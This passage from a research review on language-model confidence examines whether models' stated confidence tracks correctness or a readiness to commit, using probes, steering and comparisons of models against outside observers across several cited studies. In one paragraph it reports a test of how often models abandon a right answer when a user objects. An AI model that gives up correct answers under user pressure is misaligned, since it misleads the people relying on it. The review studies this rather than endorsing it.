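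Kumaran removed from stated confidence whatever it shared with token probability and tested what the residual predicted. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor the decision. If stated confidence also contained a readiness to commit, the residual would predict the decision but not correctness. The results for phrases matched the second prediction, with a median AUROC of 0.64 for the decision and 0.49 for correctness. When Kumaran instead removed from token probability whatever it shared with the phrases, the remainder predicted both, with medians of 0.63 for the decision and 0.69 for correctness.

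This answers the objection only in part. If a model applies a threshold to a noisy estimate, an answer that is rated too high by accident is also more likely to pass the threshold. The noise would then predict the decision without predicting correctness, just as the residual did. The noise would predict neither only if it arose when the model stated its rating and had no influence on the decision.

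Suppose a model is too confident in answers that name famous people. It would rate those answers highly and usually commit to them, although they were no more likely to be right than others. The residual would look the same whether the ratings reflected a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness. Similarly, someone who is wrongly sure of a date will bet on it. Their confidence will predict the bet better than it predicts whether the date is right, but it is still confidence that the date is right.

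In several cases the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, which means that unexpectedly high ratings tended to go with wrong answers. Kumaran sees this as strong evidence against the noisy-estimate account, but the subtraction could have caused it. If both scores are higher for famous names, the fitted line partly reflects this shared bias. Subtracting the prediction can then remove more information about correctness than the rating contained, so that higher residuals go with wrong answers.

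The analysis shows that stated confidence and the later decision share a factor that token probability does not capture and that helps little in predicting correctness. Kumaran accepts that this shared factor can still count as confidence, but objects to treating it mainly as a measure of whether the answer is right.

### The decision before the question

Kumaran also applied two probes to Gemma 4's internal state at the token just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt asking it to decide whether to commit to that answer. One probe predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other predicted whether the model would later commit to it. The AUROC reached 0.94 for the decision but only about 0.66 for correctness, and the two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. The results for Gemma 3 were similar.

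Part of this difference is expected. Gemma's decision depends only on the model and its prompt, so a probe on the model's activations could in principle predict the decision perfectly. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and no probe can find a fact that the model never learned.

As a check, Kumaran trained the same probes on activations at the end of the question, where the AUROC for the decision was only 0.68. At that point the model had not chosen an answer, but it also had not received the four options. Some of the later rise to 0.94 could therefore come from the options themselves, such as whether none or several looked plausible to the model.

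In a final test, Kumaran took the direction that separated high from low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the token-probability direction. Steering Gemma 4 with the remainder while it was deciding whether to answer changed how often it declined. Steering towards low confidence had the larger effect, probably because Gemma 4 declined only 15% of the questions without steering. Steering with the part of the token-probability direction not shared with stated confidence also changed the decision, so the model appears to rely on both signals.

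### How a report can have a source and still mislead

The experiments on Gemma 3 give good evidence that some of the model's stated confidence comes from a signal that exists before anyone asks for a rating. But they don't show that this signal estimates how likely the answer is to be true, and it may measure something else.

Researchers disagree about how much better the reports could be. Miao and Ungar think models already contain the information they need and fail to report it. In Kumaran's study, however, the probe for correctness did no better than the stated ratings and token probability combined. Miao and Ungar's probe predicted success rates across problems of varying difficulty, while Kumaran's predicted whether single answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. A model may therefore contain good information about which questions are hard for it but little about whether a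 particular answer is wrong.

If confidence is a disposition to act, a rating that predicts whether the model will commit to an answer measures it fairly well. If confidence is instead an internal representation, better evidence would be a single edit that changes both the rating and the decision. Existing experiments come close, but they steered ratings in Gemma 3 and tested the direction specific to stated confidence on decisions in Gemma 4, so they don't show that exactly the same signal controls both.

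Changing the stakes could help show whether a confidence rating reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer or its estimate that the answer is correct. Before the model rates its answer, a researcher could tell it that a wrong answer will have serious consequences. A rating of 0.70 for the answer that a bridge opened in 1932 should stay the same if it estimates correctness, because the consequences don't affect when the bridge opened, but it should fall if it reflects readiness to commit. Kumaran's two versions of the decision prompt can't serve as this test, because the models saw them after giving their ratings.

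The distinction matters to users because they mostly see answers that a model has decided to give. Once Kumaran accounted for that decision, whether an answer was correct explained at most 5% of the remaining variation in the phrases the models chose. The decision explained 11% to 48% of the variation that remained after accounting for correctness. A high rating therefore mainly indicated that the model would stand by its answer, and a user who already had the answer would learn little more from the rating about whether to check it.

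## Whether a model judges its own answers better than an observer can

The experiments on Gemma 3 suggest that some of its stated confidence comes from a signal inside the model. But that signal may contain only what an outsider could also work out, for example that the opening dates of small bridges are hard to know. Researchers can test this by giving the same question and answer to an observer, usually another language model. If a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer can't get, it should predict its own errors better than the observer. If it does no better, its confidence may be only a general estimate of how hard the question is.

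### Comparing a model with an observer

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for simple features of a model's replies. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character or whether a number was even, and trained GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions were then 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. Llama may have computed its reply internally and read the feature off it, which an observer with different parameters can't do as well. The approach failed for long outputs, such as stories.

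Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, say a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an observer could with the same amount of computation or less. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows that person the reading when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the reading. Likewise, a model that rereads its answer and finds it implausible has no advantage over an observer who reads the same answer.

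Song and colleagues responded to a proposal that a model introspects when it correctly infers its sampling temperature from its own text. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always replied "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. When the models also judged one another's sentences, they were no more accurate about their own sentences than about the others', and no better than chance on either.

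The experiment shows that a plausible self-report can depend entirely on visible text. But temperature is hard for any model to report, because the software applies it after the model has computed its logits. The model's only evidence of the setting is the text it has already generated, which an observer can also read. Uncertainty about an answer, however, could be present in the activations.

### Predicting which answers are right

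Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the comparison to correctness. They trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether each model's answers to MMLU questions were right, with and without seeing the answer. The table gives the AUROC of the predictions.

| Whose answers | Qwen, question only | Llama, question only | Qwen, with answer | Llama, with answer |
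|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama's | 0.753 | 0.747 | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor every time, even of Llama's answers. If both models had privileged access, Qwen's lead should be larger for its own answers than for Llama's. It was larger when the models saw only the question (0.031 against 0.006), but smaller when they also saw the answer (0.054 against 0.087). These results show no consistent sign of self-knowledge.

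Xiao and colleagues instead emphasise that, from the question alone, Llama predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy, while Qwen predicted Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy. That comparison is weak evidence, because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, and always predicting that it would be right would have been just as accurate.

They also compared five smaller models without training them. Qwen3 8B predicted the other four models' results with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84, while those four predicted their own with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.72. Only Mistral 7B predicted its own results better than it predicted any other model's.

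A stronger observer knows more of the right answers, which gives it an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge. If a model has learned that a bridge opened in 1931 when it actually opened in 1932, the model will probably find "1931" plausible when it rates that answer. An observer that has learned the correct year can spot the error. The observer could therefore judge the model's answers more accurately than the model does, even if the model had some private sign of its own uncertainty.

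### How agreement between models can hide private knowledge

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a particular model, the target, would answer correctly. A self-probe used the target's activations at the last token of the question. An outside probe used another model's activations for the same question. Both were trained on the same record of the target's right and wrong answers.

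The main targets were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each also served as an outside source for the others. An embedding model, which converts text into numbers but does not answer questions, was another outside source. Three question sets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) tested factual recall, and two (MATH and GSM1K) tested mathematics. The models always generated the most probable next token, so each gave one fixed answer per question.

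On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probes had a small advantage on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting other models, so they may simply represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models made private knowledge hard to detect. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Suppose Llama's activations perfectly predict whether Llama will be right but contain no information specific to Gemma, while Gemma's activations predict whether Gemma will be right with only 80% accuracy. The table shows how often each probe would correctly predict Gemma's result on 1,000 questions.

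| Questions | Number | Probe on Llama | Probe on Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 800 | 800 | 640 |
| Models disagree | 200 | 0 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

The two probes look equally good overall, although only one has private information about Gemma. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested both probes again on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions. A retrained outside probe could have succeeded by detecting whether the other model was right and predicting the opposite for Gemma.

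On these questions, the self-probes beat the outside probes in all nine combinations of target and factual test, by about 5%. They had no advantage in mathematics. More flexible probes gave the same pattern.

The 5% is the share of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the self-probe closed, not a difference of 0.05 in AUROC. In a follow-up that added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, the three smaller models' advantages on factual questions were only 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. The published figures imply that the self-probes' AUROC was only about 0.50 to 0.57 on this subset, so even a model's own activations barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones there. Qwen3 32B had a similar advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but none on Mintaka.

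The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, possibly because the model was retrieving facts from memory. Recalling a bridge's opening date depends on what a model learned in training, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which other models can represent too. On GSM1K, outside probes usually did better than self-probes, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

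In another experiment, the researchers gave the models only the names and nouns from each question. Probes on the resulting activations kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on the factual tests. Familiarity with names seems to explain much of the signal, which makes difficulty harder to distinguish from self-knowledge. For example, any model might detect that few texts mention a certain bridge, but this is a fact about the question rather than about whether a particular model learned the bridge's date.

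### Whether the disagreement test is fair

Questions on which models disagree are atypical because they tend to be near the limit of what the models know. A self-probe might handle such questions better for reasons unrelated to private knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, but the outside probes got much worse while the self-probes kept an advantage.

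This reply deals with difficulty, but the subset contains only questions where the outside model's result is the opposite of the target's. An outside probe that partly tracks its own model's success is bound to do badly on those questions, as the probe on Llama did in the example. The selection alone would therefore produce a larger fall in the outside probe's performance.

Suppose Gemma's activations contained only public information about difficulty, while Llama's also reflected Llama's own ability to answer. On the disagreements, the probe on Llama would tend to predict the wrong result for Gemma, so Gemma's self-probe would do better without using any private information. The gap would still be evidence that some model's activations, here Llama's, contain private information, but it wouldn't show how much the target's own activations had contributed.

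A third model would give a fairer comparison. Researchers could use Qwen's activations to predict Gemma's results on questions where Gemma and Llama disagree, since the choice of questions would not depend on whether Qwen was right. Without that check, the experiment is reasonable evidence for a small amount of model-specific information about factual recall. The experiment also predicted success before the model answered, and a rating of a finished answer might draw on more information.

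### Predicting and explaining behaviour

Other researchers have compared how well models and observers explain or predict a model's behaviour, and their results conflict. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1's descriptions of its own features scored 76 out of 100, while Qwen3 8B's descriptions of the same features scored 70. But Llama 3 8B, a separate and closely related model, scored 77. Every model received the activation pattern it had to describe, so Llama 3.1's advantage over Qwen3 may come more from reading a familiar format than from being the same model.

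Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also found that models have an advantage in explaining their own decisions. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. A second model used the explanation to predict the first model's decision on a similar patient. Across model families, these explanations removed 30% to 36% of the second model's prediction errors, which was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations written by other models that had made the same decision.

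In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change each model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Li and colleagues had found that the same two models predicted themselves better than each other on a narrower task, predicting whether an answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that it may need more training data to appear on a more varied task.

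Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests, including how often they would abandon a right answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24 on average. When they answered about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. On the capability test, the one closest to correctness, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model, because models largely find the same subjects hard. Failing to find self-knowledge on that test is therefore only weak evidence that models lack it, for the same reason that agreement weakened the ordinary probe comparison.

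These results are only indirect evidence about confidence. A model could predict its reply by simulating it, but simulating the reply "1932" would not show whether the bridge opened in 1932. A model that can't predict how it would react to an edited prompt might still have a useful sign that it is unsure of a date.

Even a clear advantage over observers would not show that a model represents its own uncertainty. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model uses its activations to decide whether a film review is positive, but this does not show that it is examining them. A confidence rating might similarly depend on how familiar a name is to the model, without the model representing a lack of familiarity as uncertainty about its answer.

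Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to report their own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the input did about as well as the models, so those experiments had not established privileged access either.

### An error estimate or the model's own confidence

A user who wants to know which answers to check doesn't need the model to have privileged access. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the graded MMLU answers of eight models. The trained Qwen model then predicted Llama 3 70B's errors with an AUROC of 0.849 and an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.584 and 0.200 for Llama's own P(True).

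That comparison favours the outside predictor, because Llama had no training in judging its answers. Qwen3 8B predicted its own errors with an AUROC of 0.835 after training only on its own graded answers, and 0.867 after training on those of all eight models. The other models' answers clearly helped it judge its own, though much of the improvement may come from having about eight times as many examples.

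The general predictor also worked on Phi-3-mini, a model that was not in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. It was less reliable on new kinds of question. On TriviaQA, it still ranked answers well, but its ECE was 0.105 until the researchers recalibrated it with graded examples from that test.

This predictor seems to rely mostly on whether an answer looks right, and much less on which model gave it. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the answering model's name during training lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

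An outside observer can predict a model's errors well without accurately measuring the model's own confidence. If a model repeats the same wrong date in nearly every sample, an observer that knows the right date should give the answer a score near 0. That score helps the user, but a researcher can't use it to determine how consistently the model gives that answer.

The comparisons that use an answer key can't measure how often a model would repeat its answer. A researcher interested in the model's own confidence could ask both the model and an observer to predict that frequency, then compare their predictions with actual samples. The observer could draw 100 samples itself, but that would take far more computation than one rating, so under Song and colleagues' definition, a model that gave the right figure in a single reply could still have privileged access.

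Binder and colleagues came closest to this test. They had models predict how their own replies would vary at a temperature of 1, and report that these predictions were better calibrated than an observer's. But the predictions concerned simple features of a reply, and the models had first been trained on thousands of examples of their own behaviour. Without that training, a model's confidence rating for a date it recalls could be much less informative.
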